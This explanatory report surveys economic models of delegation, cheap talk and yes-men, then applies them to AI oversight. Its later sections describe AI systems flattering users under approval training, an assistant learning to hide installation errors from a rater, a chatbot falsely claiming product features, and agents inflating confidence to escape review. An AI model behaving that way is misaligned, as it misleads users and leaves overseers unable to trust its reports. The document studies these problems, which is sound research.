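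As users gain experience, they more often let the agent run without any manual approval, from about 20 percent of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupt rises from 5 to about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. An AI classified the reasons for stopping, and the data do not show whether the agent or its users stopped at the right moments. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

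### Designing a machine for the cases people hand over

If people often review badly, a designer might prefer to let them delegate some decisions entirely to a machine and make the rest themselves. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the most accurate machine available can be the wrong choice for this when the human and the machine see different features of a case.

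In their model, the human has to treat all cases that look the same to her in the same way. For each group of such cases, she compares the machine's average performance with her own and either hands over the whole group or decides every case herself. She does not see the machine's choice before it acts. The loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the correct one.

One of their examples is an AI agent that books flights. The numbers here are invented for this report. The decision is the most a traveler should pay, in hundreds of dollars. For business trips, her employer's rules make the right limit 10. For personal trips, it is 2 when fares are low and 6 when they are high. She knows the kind of trip but not whether fares are low or high, and the agent has information only about fares. All four combinations are equally likely.

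On her own, she gets business trips exactly right. For personal trips she chooses 4, which is off by 2 either way, so her loss is 4. Her average loss is 2.

The machine that is most accurate over all trips compromises between business and personal ones, choosing 6 in a cheap market and 8 in an expensive one. A second machine treats every trip as personal and chooses 2 and 6 respectively.

| Average loss | Most accurate machine | Machine built for personal trips |
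|---|---|---|
| Machine decides business trips | 10 | 40 |
| Machine decides personal trips | 10 | 0 |
| Machine decides all trips | 10 | 20 |
| Traveler hands over trips only where it helps | 2 | 0 |

The traveler never uses the first machine, because it does worse than she does on both kinds of trip. She gives the second machine all her personal trips and keeps the business trips, so every decision is correct. Although the second machine is twice as bad on its own, it is much more useful to her because all its errors are on business trips.

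She needs to know how well the machine performs in each category, and real users may not know this. The radiologists' results suggest caution, since people who misjudge their own accuracy would also hand over the wrong cases to the machine.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best machine is NP-hard in general, but they give efficient methods for some situations, such as when either party sees only a few features. A designer could also release a machine, observe where people use it, retrain it for those cases and repeat. This often worked quite well in simulations, but it can settle on a design that isn't the best. In the flight example, this process would fail at the first step if the designer began with the most accurate machine, because nobody would use it, leaving no cases to retrain it on.

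## An executive and a manager with different aims

The traveler and her booking agent had no conflict over the right price, but in a firm, the person who proposes a project often gains from making it bigger. *Allocation of Decision-making Authority* (Harris and Raviv, 2005) models a chief executive and a division manager who must settle how much to invest. Each privately knows something about the most profitable amount, but the manager wants to invest more than that because he values "empire". Because their aims differ, neither tells the other everything.

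Suppose the right budget for a new product is x + y million dollars. The manager knows x, the engineering cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The executive knows y, the amount the firm's other plans add, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and w. A larger w means she has more private information. The manager wants 0.1 million dollars more than the right budget. Each party's loss is the square of the difference, in millions of dollars, between the actual budget and the one that party wants.

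### What a biased manager can credibly say

If the executive sets the budget after hearing from the manager, she cannot take any precise figure from him at face value. If she took his word for x, he would overstate it by 0.1. If she then subtracted 0.1, he would overstate it by 0.2, and so on. That leaves the equilibria of Crawford and Sobel, in which he reports only a range. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired an error in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

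In this example the manager can credibly say "low", meaning that x is below 0.3, or "high". The executive budgets the middle of the interval plus y, which is 0.15 + y after "low" and 0.65 + y after "high". A manager whose x is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4 + y, which is halfway between the two, so he does not care which word he uses. If x is lower, the budget after "low" is closer even to his inflated target, so he tells the truth. The executive's private information does not affect his choice here, because she adds the same y in either case.

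A manager at a boundary is indifferent only if each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Two intervals, of lengths 0.3 and 0.7, fit between 0 and 1, but three do not, because the second would have to be longer than 0.4 and the third longer than 0.8.

When the executive knows only that x lies in an interval of length ℓ, her average loss is ℓ²/12. Her expected loss is therefore

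0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 1/48 + 0.01 ≈ 0.031.

She would lose 1/48 if the two intervals were equal, and the other 0.01 of her loss arises because they are unequal. With no message, she would lose 1/12, or 0.083.

The manager does not benefit from any of this. The executive's budgets are right for her on average, so they average 0.1 less than he wants. The vagueness adds to his loss, which totals 0.041. If he could commit to telling the truth, his loss would be 0.01 and the executive's would be zero.

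### Handing over the decision

If the manager decides without hearing from the executive, he knows x but has to use the average of y. He sets the budget at x + w/2 + 0.1, and her expected loss is

0.01 + w²/12.

His bias accounts for the 0.01 and his ignorance of y for the rest. The total is less than 1/48 + 0.01 only when w is below 0.5, so she should keep control when w is above that.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) covers the case of an executive with no private information (w = 0). In its model, she prefers delegating to a better-informed manager over consulting him, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Even a small bias makes his messages much less informative, but it barely changes the decision he would make. If he wanted only 0.01 more than she did, he could credibly distinguish seven intervals, and she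 would still lose 0.0033 by consulting him. She would lose only 0.0001 if he made the decision himself.

An executive who delegates can also advise the manager first. Now she is the biased sender, because he will add 0.1 to whatever he thinks right and she wants to talk him down. By the same reasoning as before, her intervals must differ in length by 0.4, with the longer one at the bottom. Two intervals are possible only if w exceeds 0.4. The manager's remaining uncertainty about y then costs w²/48 + 0.01, his bias costs another 0.01, and her expected loss is

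w²/48 + 0.02.

This is below 1/48 + 0.01 if w² is less than 0.52, which raises the cut-off to about 0.72.

| Executive's expected loss | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She decides after hearing him | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| He decides without hearing her | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| He decides after hearing her | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.033 |

At w = 0.6, for instance, her advice amounts to saying whether y is above or below 0.5. Even this crude advice is enough to make delegation the better choice.

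These figures assume that she decides who will be in charge before she learns y. Harris and Raviv identify situations in which a chief executive would prefer to commit to that choice in advance, and the example with w = 0.3 is one. If she waits until she knows y, she would like to delegate when y is higher than the manager expects, since he always adds 0.1. He realizes this, takes delegation as a sign that y is high, and budgets more, which makes her less willing to delegate. In equilibrium she delegates only when y is in the top 0.15 of its range, and her expected loss is 0.021, compared with 0.0175 if she had promised in advance to delegate.

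Harris and Raviv also find that the executive delegates more often when the manager's information is more important and less often when hers is. A worse conflict of interest can make her more willing to delegate, because it can harm the manager's reports more than it harms his decisions. In the budget example without advice from her, she keeps control once w reaches 0.40 if the manager wants 0.05 more, but only once it reaches 0.50 if he wants 0.1 more. Once he wants more than 0.25 extra, he can convey nothing, so further bias only makes delegation worse, and above 0.29 she should never delegate.

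Near that limit she might use a go-between, as Dessein shows for some cases. Suppose w = 0 and the manager wants 0.27 more than she does. She loses 0.083 by deciding alone and 0.073 by delegating to him. If she gives the decision to a go-between who wants 0.135 more than she does, the manager can credibly tell the go-between whether x is low or high, and her loss falls to 0.057.

Firms seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms* reports a 2011 survey of more than 1,000 CEOs and CFOs, in which CEOs were less likely to delegate when they were particularly knowledgeable about a project. CEOs with a long tenure or an MBA were also less likely to delegate, so knowledge may not be the only reason for keeping control.

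All of this takes the manager's knowledge as given. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) shows that some disagreement can be useful when he still has to do the research. In its opening example, a president and a minister choose between two policies, and choosing the right one is worth 1 to each of them. Suppose the president is 80 percent sure which policy is right, and finding out would reduce the minister's payoff by 0.3. A minister who shared her opinion would expect 0.8 from acting on it and 0.7 from investigating, so he would not investigate. A minister who was only 60 percent sure would expect 0.6 from acting on his opinion, so he would investigate, and the president would get the right policy every time. In the paper's fuller model, the minister can choose what to look into, and the president does best with someone who leans the same way as she does,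 but less strongly.

### Why a veto is not control

So far the executive has either set the budget herself or let the manager set it. Many reviewers can do neither. The warehouse supervisor could stop a retrieval but could not ask for a slower one, and a patient can refuse a treatment but not prescribe another. Someone with only a veto chooses between the proposal and a default, which is whatever happens if she says no.

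An executive with full control can trim any proposal, which is why the manager is vague. If she has only a veto, he can ask for exactly what he wants whenever the default would be worse for her than his request. Suppose w = 0 and the default budget is zero. If x is 0.5, the manager proposes 0.6. She can work out that the right figure is 0.5, but she accepts because 0.6 is much closer to it than zero.

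He has to be more careful when x is small. If he always proposed x + 0.1, she would reject anything below 0.2, since zero would be closer to the right amount. If x were 0.08, he would then propose 0.2 to avoid rejection, so she would start to doubt proposals of 0.2 too. In one equilibrium, he proposes 0.1 when x is below 0.1, 0.3 when it is between 0.1 and 0.2, and x + 0.1 above that. She approves every proposal. Her expected loss is 0.0107, slightly more than the 0.01 she would lose by giving up the veto.

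Lubensky and Schmidbauer's *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation* (2016) explains that consultation makes communication noisy but leaves actions right on average, while delegation uses all the agent's information but leads to excessive actions. A veto leads to both noisy communication and excessive actions. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Lubensky and Schmidbauer strengthen this result by proving that no veto equilibrium in that setting is more informative than the one Dessein used. An earlier paper by Marino had found that a veto can be better than full delegation. Lubensky and Schmidbauer attribute the difference to Marino's assumptions about which states of the world are likely.

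The default also matters a great deal. Suppose the product gets a standard budget of 0.9 if the executive refuses the manager's proposal. When x is below 0.8, the manager proposes x + 0.1, and she accepts because 0.9 would be even further from the right amount. When x is higher, he wants more than 0.9 but cannot get it, and the standard budget is about right. Her loss is 0.0087, which is better than under full delegation and the same as if she had capped his budget at 0.9. This generous default, which few people would think of, works because the manager's bias is upward.

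Lubensky and Schmidbauer apply their model to a doctor who earns more from extra treatment. The patient is harmed by overtreatment and also by diagnoses that the doctor slants to keep the patient from refusing. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that the second harm can be greater than the first, so a study that measures only the amount of treatment would miss much of the harm.

### One signature or two

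Some projects can only be accepted or rejected, not scaled down. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014) study this case in *Accept or Reject?*, using bank loans and journal articles as examples. If the manager's bias is small, an executive with no evidence of her own does equally well by delegating the decision or by hearing his recommendation and deciding herself. When both have private evidence, she does better to hear his recommendation and decide herself.

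Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm gains 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad. The manager gets an extra 0.5 if it is good. The executive and the manager each privately see a score between 0 and 1. Good projects tend to get high scores, with probability density 2s at a score of s, and bad ones low scores, with density 2(1 − s). In the model of Garfagnini and colleagues, these invented payoffs lead to the following results.

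| Arrangement | Manager says yes above a score of | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Executive decides alone | — | 0.250 |
| Manager decides alone | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| Both must vote yes | 0.23 | 0.291 |
| Executive decides after his recommendation | 0.31 | 0.304 |

The manager is least careful when a project needs a yes vote from both him and the executive. His vote matters only if she also votes yes, in which case she has probably seen something encouraging, so he can vote for weak projects. When she only consults him, she approves the project regardless of his advice if her score is above 0.84 and refuses it if her score is below 0.34. His recommendation matters only between those limits, where her evidence is inconclusive, so he has to take more care.

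The executive could get the same 0.304 by delegating only when her score was inconclusive, because the manager would understand why she had asked him. But consultation allows more than two messages, such as "definitely", "probably" and "no", and Garfagnini and colleagues prove that this can make consultation strictly better. Requiring a second signature on everything therefore uses less of what the two people know than a conversation after which one of them makes the final decision.

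### Paying for bad news

In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) ask how a principal should pay an agent who can foresee failure. They quote the film producer Samuel Goldwyn, who told his staff after a string of flops to say what was wrong with him and M.G.M., "even if it means losing your job." In their model, the agent first chooses how hard to work. He then privately learns x, the probability that the project will succeed, and reports it to the principal, who can let the project continue or cancel it.

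If she never intervenes, she can get an honest report without paying extra for it. She pays a bonus for success and nothing for failure, whatever he reported, so he has no reason to lie. She can even use his warning, as long as she does not disturb the project. For example, she could license a rival technology as insurance and still see how his project turns out.

If the executive cancels a project, nobody learns how it would have ended, and the result was her only evidence of the manager's effort. A manager who expects to lose his bonus if he gives a warning will keep quiet, so she has to pay him for the warning. With that payment, he loses less if the project is bad, which weakens his reason to work hard, so she has to raise the bonus for success. A manager who gives a warning earns less than one who succeeds but more than one who fails without warning.

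For example, suppose a project earns 30 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, so it is worth continuing only if x, its chance of success, is above one half. If the manager does not work hard, x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Hard work costs him 0.6 and has the same effect as drawing x twice and keeping the higher number. His pay cannot be negative.

| Executive's policy | Bonus for success | Pay for a warning that ends the project | Expected project value | Expected pay | She keeps |
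|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | 3.60 | — | 10.0 | 2.4 | 7.60 |
| Cancel if x is below 1/3 | 4.86 | 1.62 | 11.85 | 3.3 | 8.55 |
| Cancel if x is below 1/2 | 7.20 | 3.60 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 7.40 |
| Cancel if x is below 1/2, no reward for effort | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.50 |

The executive's best policy is to cancel at about one third and let some projects continue even though she expects them to lose money. Stopping every bad project would raise the value of the projects by another 0.65 but add 1.8 to the manager's pay.

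This policy is hard for the executive to keep. When the manager reports that x is 0.4, the project has an expected loss of 6, and she will want to cancel it despite having promised not to. He can foresee this, and he expects 0.4 × 4.86 = 1.94 from continuing but would get only 1.62 for a cancelled project, so he reports a higher number. If she cannot commit herself, the only policy consistent with honest reports is to cancel everything below one half. In this example she would then do better not to ask for warnings, since 7.60 is more than 7.40 or 7.50.

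Levitt and Snyder solve this by letting the manager cancel the project himself. With a bonus of 4.86 and a cancellation payment of 1.62, he stops exactly when x is below one third, and the executive does not need to see his report. If she cannot give up the authority to cancel, she can make herself less likely to use it. Levitt and Snyder mention moving the team off site with its own budget, or being too busy to interfere.

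They acknowledge that they lack systematic data, and instead cite examples such as shorter sentences for people who plead guilty. Independent auditors fit the theory too, because an auditor who had no part in the work loses nothing by reporting that it is failing. The problem is familiar in software development. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) write in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* that staff reluctance to pass on bad news can make runaway projects worse.

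The theory's conclusions also depend on what the executive can do. If she could cancel projects at random, she might occasionally let one that looks doomed continue and promise the manager an enormous bonus if it succeeds. Levitt and Snyder show that this can get arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome, but only with bonuses that grow without limit.

### When the executive has her own evidence

In the budget example, the executive's private information did not affect the manager's message, because x and y were separate matters. If she also has evidence about x, his message usually becomes less informative. Suppose she weights his report and her own estimate equally. He then has to overstate x by 0.2 to move the budget by 0.1, so he behaves like a manager with twice the bias. The boundary between "low" and "high" drops from 0.3 to 0.1. If she gave his report less than 40 percent of the weight,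 he could convey nothing.

In *Cheap talk with two-sided private information*, Moreno de Barreda (2024) notes that a decision-maker with her own evidence makes smaller mistakes after a vague message, so vagueness hurts the expert less. Her evidence also exposes him to risk, since he no longer knows exactly how she will respond. Garfagnini and colleagues report that, in the standard model with squared losses, communication gets worse as her evidence gets more precise. The effect can be drastic when the world has only a few possible states. In *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, a decision-maker who knows as much as the expert can learn nothing from him, however small his bias.

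Ishida and Shimizu (2012), in *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?*, however, found a case in which the receiver's prior knowledge increases what the sender conveys. Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023), in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, work through another, in which an executive must choose policy A, policy B or neither. One of the two policies is right, with equal probability, and she adopts a policy only if she is at least 60 percent sure it is right. Her adviser knows which one is right, but he gets a payoff of 3 if she adopts A, 4 if she adopts B and 1 if she adopts neither, whichever policy is right.

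In the adviser's best equilibrium, he always recommends B when B is right and also recommends it two thirds of the time when A is right. His recommendation of B then leaves her exactly 60 percent sure that B is right, and she follows it two times out of three. If she also has a private clue that is right 55 percent of the time, a false recommendation of B becomes riskier, because her clue will probably contradict it. In the new equilibrium, a recommendation of B leaves her 60 percent sure even when her clue points to A. This requires him to recommend B less often when A is right, 55 percent of the time instead of 67 percent. She learns more from him, and his average payoff rises slightly, from 3 to 3.09, because her clue tends to support him when he is telling the truth.

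This works only if he is willing to admit that A is right. Arieli and colleagues add a third policy that is worth 0 to him and that she would adopt if she were at least 80 percent sure of A. To keep his payoff of 3, he would now have to send each message sometimes when A is right and sometimes when B is. He would do that only if the two messages were equally good for him in both situations, and even the faintest private clue makes this impossible. With such a clue he can no longer get 3, although an equilibrium worth 2 to him can survive.

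The executive can gain most from private information that tells her how to interpret what the manager sees. In Ivanov and Sam's *Cheap talk with private signal structures*, the receiver (here, the executive) secretly chooses what kind of signal the sender (the manager) will get. If she picks at random between two perfectly informative kinds, she can learn the whole truth from him, however large his bias.

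Imagine that the manager reads x from a gauge that the executive has set up. On a coin toss, she has either left the scale as it is or reversed it, so that 0.7 means 0.3, and only she knows which. If he adds d to his reading, the budget goes up by d when the scale is normal and down by d when it is reversed. He wants it to be 0.1 too high, so his expected loss is

½(d − 0.1)² + ½(−d − 0.1)² = d² + 0.01,

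which is smallest when d is zero. He still wants a bigger budget, but he does not know which way to lie. The arrangement fails as soon as he finds out how she set the gauge, or if he already knows enough about x to guess.

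## Subordinates who report what the supervisor already believes

The division manager slanted his reports because he wanted a bigger budget. A subordinate with no stake in the decision may also slant his reports toward what he thinks his supervisor believes, if his reward depends on her approval and she judges his reports against her own private view. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced this conformity to the firm's need to motivate its workers.

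### Why the worker shades his report

A supervisor needs to estimate a number X, such as the best setting for a machine. A worker can investigate to get a noisy signal S of X, and the harder he works, the smaller the noise. The supervisor also has her own noisy signal, B. The blog essay *Why Yes Men* explains that if nobody will ever learn more about X, she can reward careful work only by paying the worker more the closer his report is to B.

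This rule works well as long as he knows nothing about B. His best guess of her signal is then also his best guess of the truth, so he reports that, and working harder brings him closer to B on average. The rule causes problems when he also picks up a hint H of what she thinks, perhaps from her remarks in meetings. The hint equals B plus noise, so it adds nothing to what she knows about X, but it helps him predict B.

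Suppose his pay falls with the square of the gap between his report and B. The errors are independent and follow bell curves, and neither party had any idea of X beforehand. Write σ_S², σ_B² and σ_H² for the variances of the errors in S, B and H. His own signal misses B by both his error and hers, so as a prediction of B it has a variance of σ_S² + σ_B². The hint misses B only by σ_H². He does best to weight each by its precision and report

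R = wS + (1 − w)H, where w = σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_S² + σ_B²).

The supervisor knows B, so she can subtract the part of the subordinate's report that repeats it. But she doesn't know exactly what hint he picked up, so she can't remove its error. Her correction leaves her with S plus (1 − w)/w times that error. If he knows B exactly, w is zero, so he reports her own view back to her and she learns nothing.

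### How much she loses

In an invented example, the typical errors (standard deviations) are 3 units for the worker's signal, 4 for the supervisor's and 5 for the hint. Then w = 25/(25 + 9 + 16) = 0.5. If the worker's investigation points to 60 and the hint to 50, he reports 55.

The supervisor's own estimate has a variance of 16. An honest report would reduce it to 1/(1/9 + 1/16) = 5.76. She can extract only a signal with a variance of 9 + 25 = 34 from the shaded report, which reduces her variance to 1/(1/34 + 1/16) = 10.88. Her variance falls by 5.12 instead of 10.24, so she loses half of what his signal was worth to her. In this model, the share she keeps always equals w.

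| Typical error of the hint | Weight on his own signal (w) | Her typical error after the report | His gain from a little more accuracy, relative to no hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 100% | 2.40 | 100% |
| 10 | 80% | 2.79 | 64% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.30 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 20% | 3.74 | 4% |
| Exact hint | 0% | 4.00 | 0% |

She may not notice the loss. Her best estimate of X puts 64 percent of the weight on his report and 36 percent on her own signal, whether the report is honest or shaded. Shading halves the gap between the two signals, but on average half of the gap that remains comes from the error in the hint, and the two effects cancel. But if she believes a shaded report is honest, she is overconfident, because she thinks her typical error is 2.4 when it is 3.3. She also finds that he agrees with her more than an honest worker would. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026)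 describes a similar effect for chatbots. If a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, even a user who updates by Bayes' rule can grow more confident without getting closer to the truth.

### Honesty against effort

The table's last column shows a second loss. With a hint as good as the one in the example, a small improvement in the worker's accuracy brings him only a quarter as much extra pay, because he relies less on his own signal. To get the same care from him, the supervisor would have to make the bonus four times as steep.

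A steeper bonus can make him less honest, though. Suppose he dislikes misstating what he found, so his utility falls by k times the square of the misstatement, while his bonus falls by b times the square of the gap between his report and B. He then moves only a fraction b/(b + k) of the way from S to the shaded report. Lowering b brings his report closer to S but gives him less reason to investigate.

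With a flat salary, b is zero, and he reports honestly but does only a quick job. If his quick estimate has a typical error of 5, she ends up with an error of 3.1 and pays no bonus. Careful work under a bonus so steep that his discomfort hardly matters would leave her with an error of 3.3. The flat salary does worse only if his quick estimate's typical error exceeds 5.8. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to keep workers honest by forgoing incentive pay. He also expects more centralized decisions, which makes sense if a subordinate's advice has lost half its value.

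Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can induce both effort and truthful reporting. In the example, the supervisor could ask the worker to report S and H separately, calculate the weighted average herself, and pay him by how close it comes to B. He would gain nothing by misreporting either number, and she would learn S itself. But she would have to know how large all three errors are, and he would have to tell her openly what he thinks she believes.

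### AI systems trained on approval

Many developers train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes responses with a high predicted reward more likely. Approval then serves as the bonus, and the user's message often hints at what she believes. Researchers call the resulting conformity sycophancy. *Pander Score* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as support for a claim that follows the user's apparent stance more than any new evidence she has supplied would justify.

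Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how often a model agrees with users and how people rate it. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time on one benchmark. An instruction to put accuracy before agreement reduced this to 54.8 percent. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model was accurate 59.6 percent of the time by default and 81.9 percent with the instruction. Yet among about 400 people who discussed policy or revised emails with one of four versions, those who used the version told to put accuracy first rated it less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy than the default. Instructing the model to flatter more did not raise its ratings above the default's.

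The preference is weaker in the data that developers train on. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human comparisons. Raters preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was legitimate, because the user was right. For invalid moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in a collection of votes by ordinary users and −2.3 in one designed to capture diverse values, so the margin depends a lot on who rates the responses and what developers ask of them.

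Training on ratings can amplify a model's existing tendency to agree with false beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes training that maximizes reward while keeping the model close to its original behavior. This training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. If β is 1 and agreeing with a false belief earns 1 more unit of reward than correcting it, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 2.7. A model that agreed 30 percent of the time before training would then agree 54 percent of the time, but one that agreed 1 percent of the time would reach only 2.7 percent.

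That tendency can be strong before a model is trained on any ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. After training on example answers, but before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models were small, and the example answers may have come from people or systems that had learned to please. Still, the results make it unlikely that Prendergast's incentive is the main source of sycophancy in these models.

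The hint has the effect we would expect from his model. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before her question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater may also have a private view of the work itself, if she sees only part of it. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an AI assistant installs software, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can install the software normally or with a setting that suppresses error messages.

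Suppose installation succeeds half the time, with these invented payoffs: 10 for success, −4 for a failure the user can see, −8 for a hidden failure, and 0 for not trying. Normal installation is then worth 3 on average, and installation with hidden errors is worth only 1. But a rater who finds no message in the log can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she assigns probability p to a hidden failure, she values a log without a message at −8p. She therefore values installation with hidden errors at ½(10) + ½(−8p) = 5 − 4p, which is more than 3 whenever p is below one half. In that case her ratings train the assistant to hide errors, and from then on every log without a message comes from a hidden failure.

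Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same view, training on unlimited ratings of this kind produces an agent that does whatever looks best given the rater's beliefs. If that differs from what is actually best, the agent must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, it looks better by increasing how much the rater overestimates its work. In overjustification, it gives up real value to keep her from underestimating its work. For instance, an assistant whose rater distrusts empty logs may learn to print long ones that she would rather not read.

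Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, observed the inflation in a simulated shop. While a chatbot was being trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose but the real value of their purchases fell below zero. In one case, a customer wanted an 8K screen, and the chatbot falsely said that two of the products had one.

If designers know what the rater believes about the parts she can't see, they can correct for it. This correction produced the best behavior in three of four small tests by Lang and colleagues. In other cases, though, different goals would lead to exactly the same ratings, so more ratings cannot show which goal is right. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests showing the reward model only what the rater saw, so that it does not attach her approval to events she knew nothing about.

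### Hiding the reviewer's view

The simplest remedy is for the supervisor to keep her view to herself until the worker has reported. In the example, this brings her error back to 2.4 and restores his full return on accuracy without extra pay. *Why Yes Men* observes that real bosses with yes-men usually share their views first. One explanation it offers is that these bosses' own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, also warn that monitoring supervisors' decisions can create yes-men.

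A supervisor who hides her views from a worker may fail to tell him where he ought to look. She can limit this problem by telling him what she wants and withholding only her beliefs about the facts. The contractor needed to know about the owner's lease, but he didn't need her opinion of the wall.

Telling an AI to ignore the user's view works less well than withholding that view. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 still showed a clear bias toward the user when told to disregard which party she was, and became biased against her when told not to be sycophantic. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had more success prompting models to consider what they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, and they still responded to real evidence. Developers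 can also intervene inside the model. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) disabled a few components that carry the user's stated opinion, which greatly reduced sycophancy and left accuracy largely intact. But a different set of components responds to a bare "Are you sure?", so the same fix may not work for both.

### Later outcomes and independent reviewers

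If X eventually becomes known, the supervisor can pay the worker for closeness to X instead of closeness to B. In the example, he then puts 82 percent of the weight on his own signal and 18 percent on the hint, and her error is 2.5. He still uses the hint because her view is evidence about X, but she already has that evidence, so the hint only adds noise for her. If X becomes known only half the time and she pays for closeness to B otherwise, her error is 2.8. Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, likewise find that competition for promotion produces yes-men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives later.

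Outcomes can take years, and a rejected proposal may never have one. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen after the customer's choice and showed the result to the rater before she judged the chatbot. Real value and satisfaction then rose together. The simulation can be wrong, but its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. Most of the raters were language models, although the method also did better in a study with people.

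Checking only the surprising answers can encourage flattery. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI to seem as reliable on a user's topic as advertised, but isn't directly rewarded when the AI agrees with her. A more reliable source departs further from what the user expected, so exaggerating can make the AI seem more reliable. If she checks a quarter of all answers regardless of content, the company does best to exaggerate, by 19 percent in their numerical example. If she instead seldom checks unsurprising answers but checks very surprising ones at about the same rate as before, the AI shades about 85 percent of its assessments toward her view. In this model, no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy, but a reviewer who wants to avoid flattery should still check some of the answers she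 agrees with.

The supervisor can instead pay the worker according to how close his report is to an independent reviewer's estimate. If he has no hint about that estimate, his best prediction of it is his best estimate of X, so he reports just as he would if he were paid by the outcome, and the supervisor's error is again 2.5. The reviewer need not be very accurate, although her mistakes make his pay depend more on luck. But if she has absorbed the supervisor's opinion, the worker's hint about that opinion also helps him predict her estimate. Her time also costs money, and a cheaper automated judge may have its own biases. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judging criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, inappropriate agreement ended up 2.95 points higher than with criteria that played those values down.

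A supervisor can also compare two agents. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), a judge with a rough private signal must choose between an expert and an uninformed rival, both of whom want her to pick them. She can reject an answer that contradicts her signal, but sometimes both answers fit. If she then chooses at random, pandering returns, because moderate answers are more likely to fit whatever signal she has. The expert can do no better than to tell the truth if she instead chooses the more extreme answer.

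## Confidence reports that decide whether a person reviews

A principal who cannot check everything can ask the agent how likely each proposal is to succeed, and review only the doubtful ones. This saves her attention for the cases that need it, as long as the agent reports honestly. But an agent that gains from avoiding review has a reason to exaggerate its confidence. The fear of losing her trust might restrain it, and so might rewards that depend on the accuracy of its reports.

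### An agent with only a reputation to lose

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent and a user (the principal) over two rounds. In each round, the user either does a task herself, which always works, or hands it to the agent, which may fail. In the paper's experiments, a finished task is worth 1 to her, doing it herself takes effort worth 0.50, and the agent charges 0.10 whether or not it succeeds. She therefore gains 0.50 by working alone and an average of p − 0.10 by delegating, where p is the agent's chance of success, so she should delegate if p is above 0.60.

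The agent knows p, which is 0.85 for an easy task and 0.15 for a hard one, and reports either "high" or "low". Able agents find 80 percent of tasks easy, and less able ones 20 percent. Honest agents always report truthfully, while strategic agents care only about their fees. The user does not know which kind of agent she has, and she sees how a task turns out only if she delegates it.

In the last round, a strategic agent has no reputation left to protect, so it reports "high" on every task, because only a high report can earn it the fee. Suppose the user thinks that half of all agents are honest and, independently, that half are able. Two-thirds of high reports then come from easy tasks, and the chance of success after a high report is 62 percent, so she delegates. If she thought only 30 percent of agents were honest, the chance would be 56 percent and she would do every task herself, even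 though a high report from an honest agent is a good reason to delegate.

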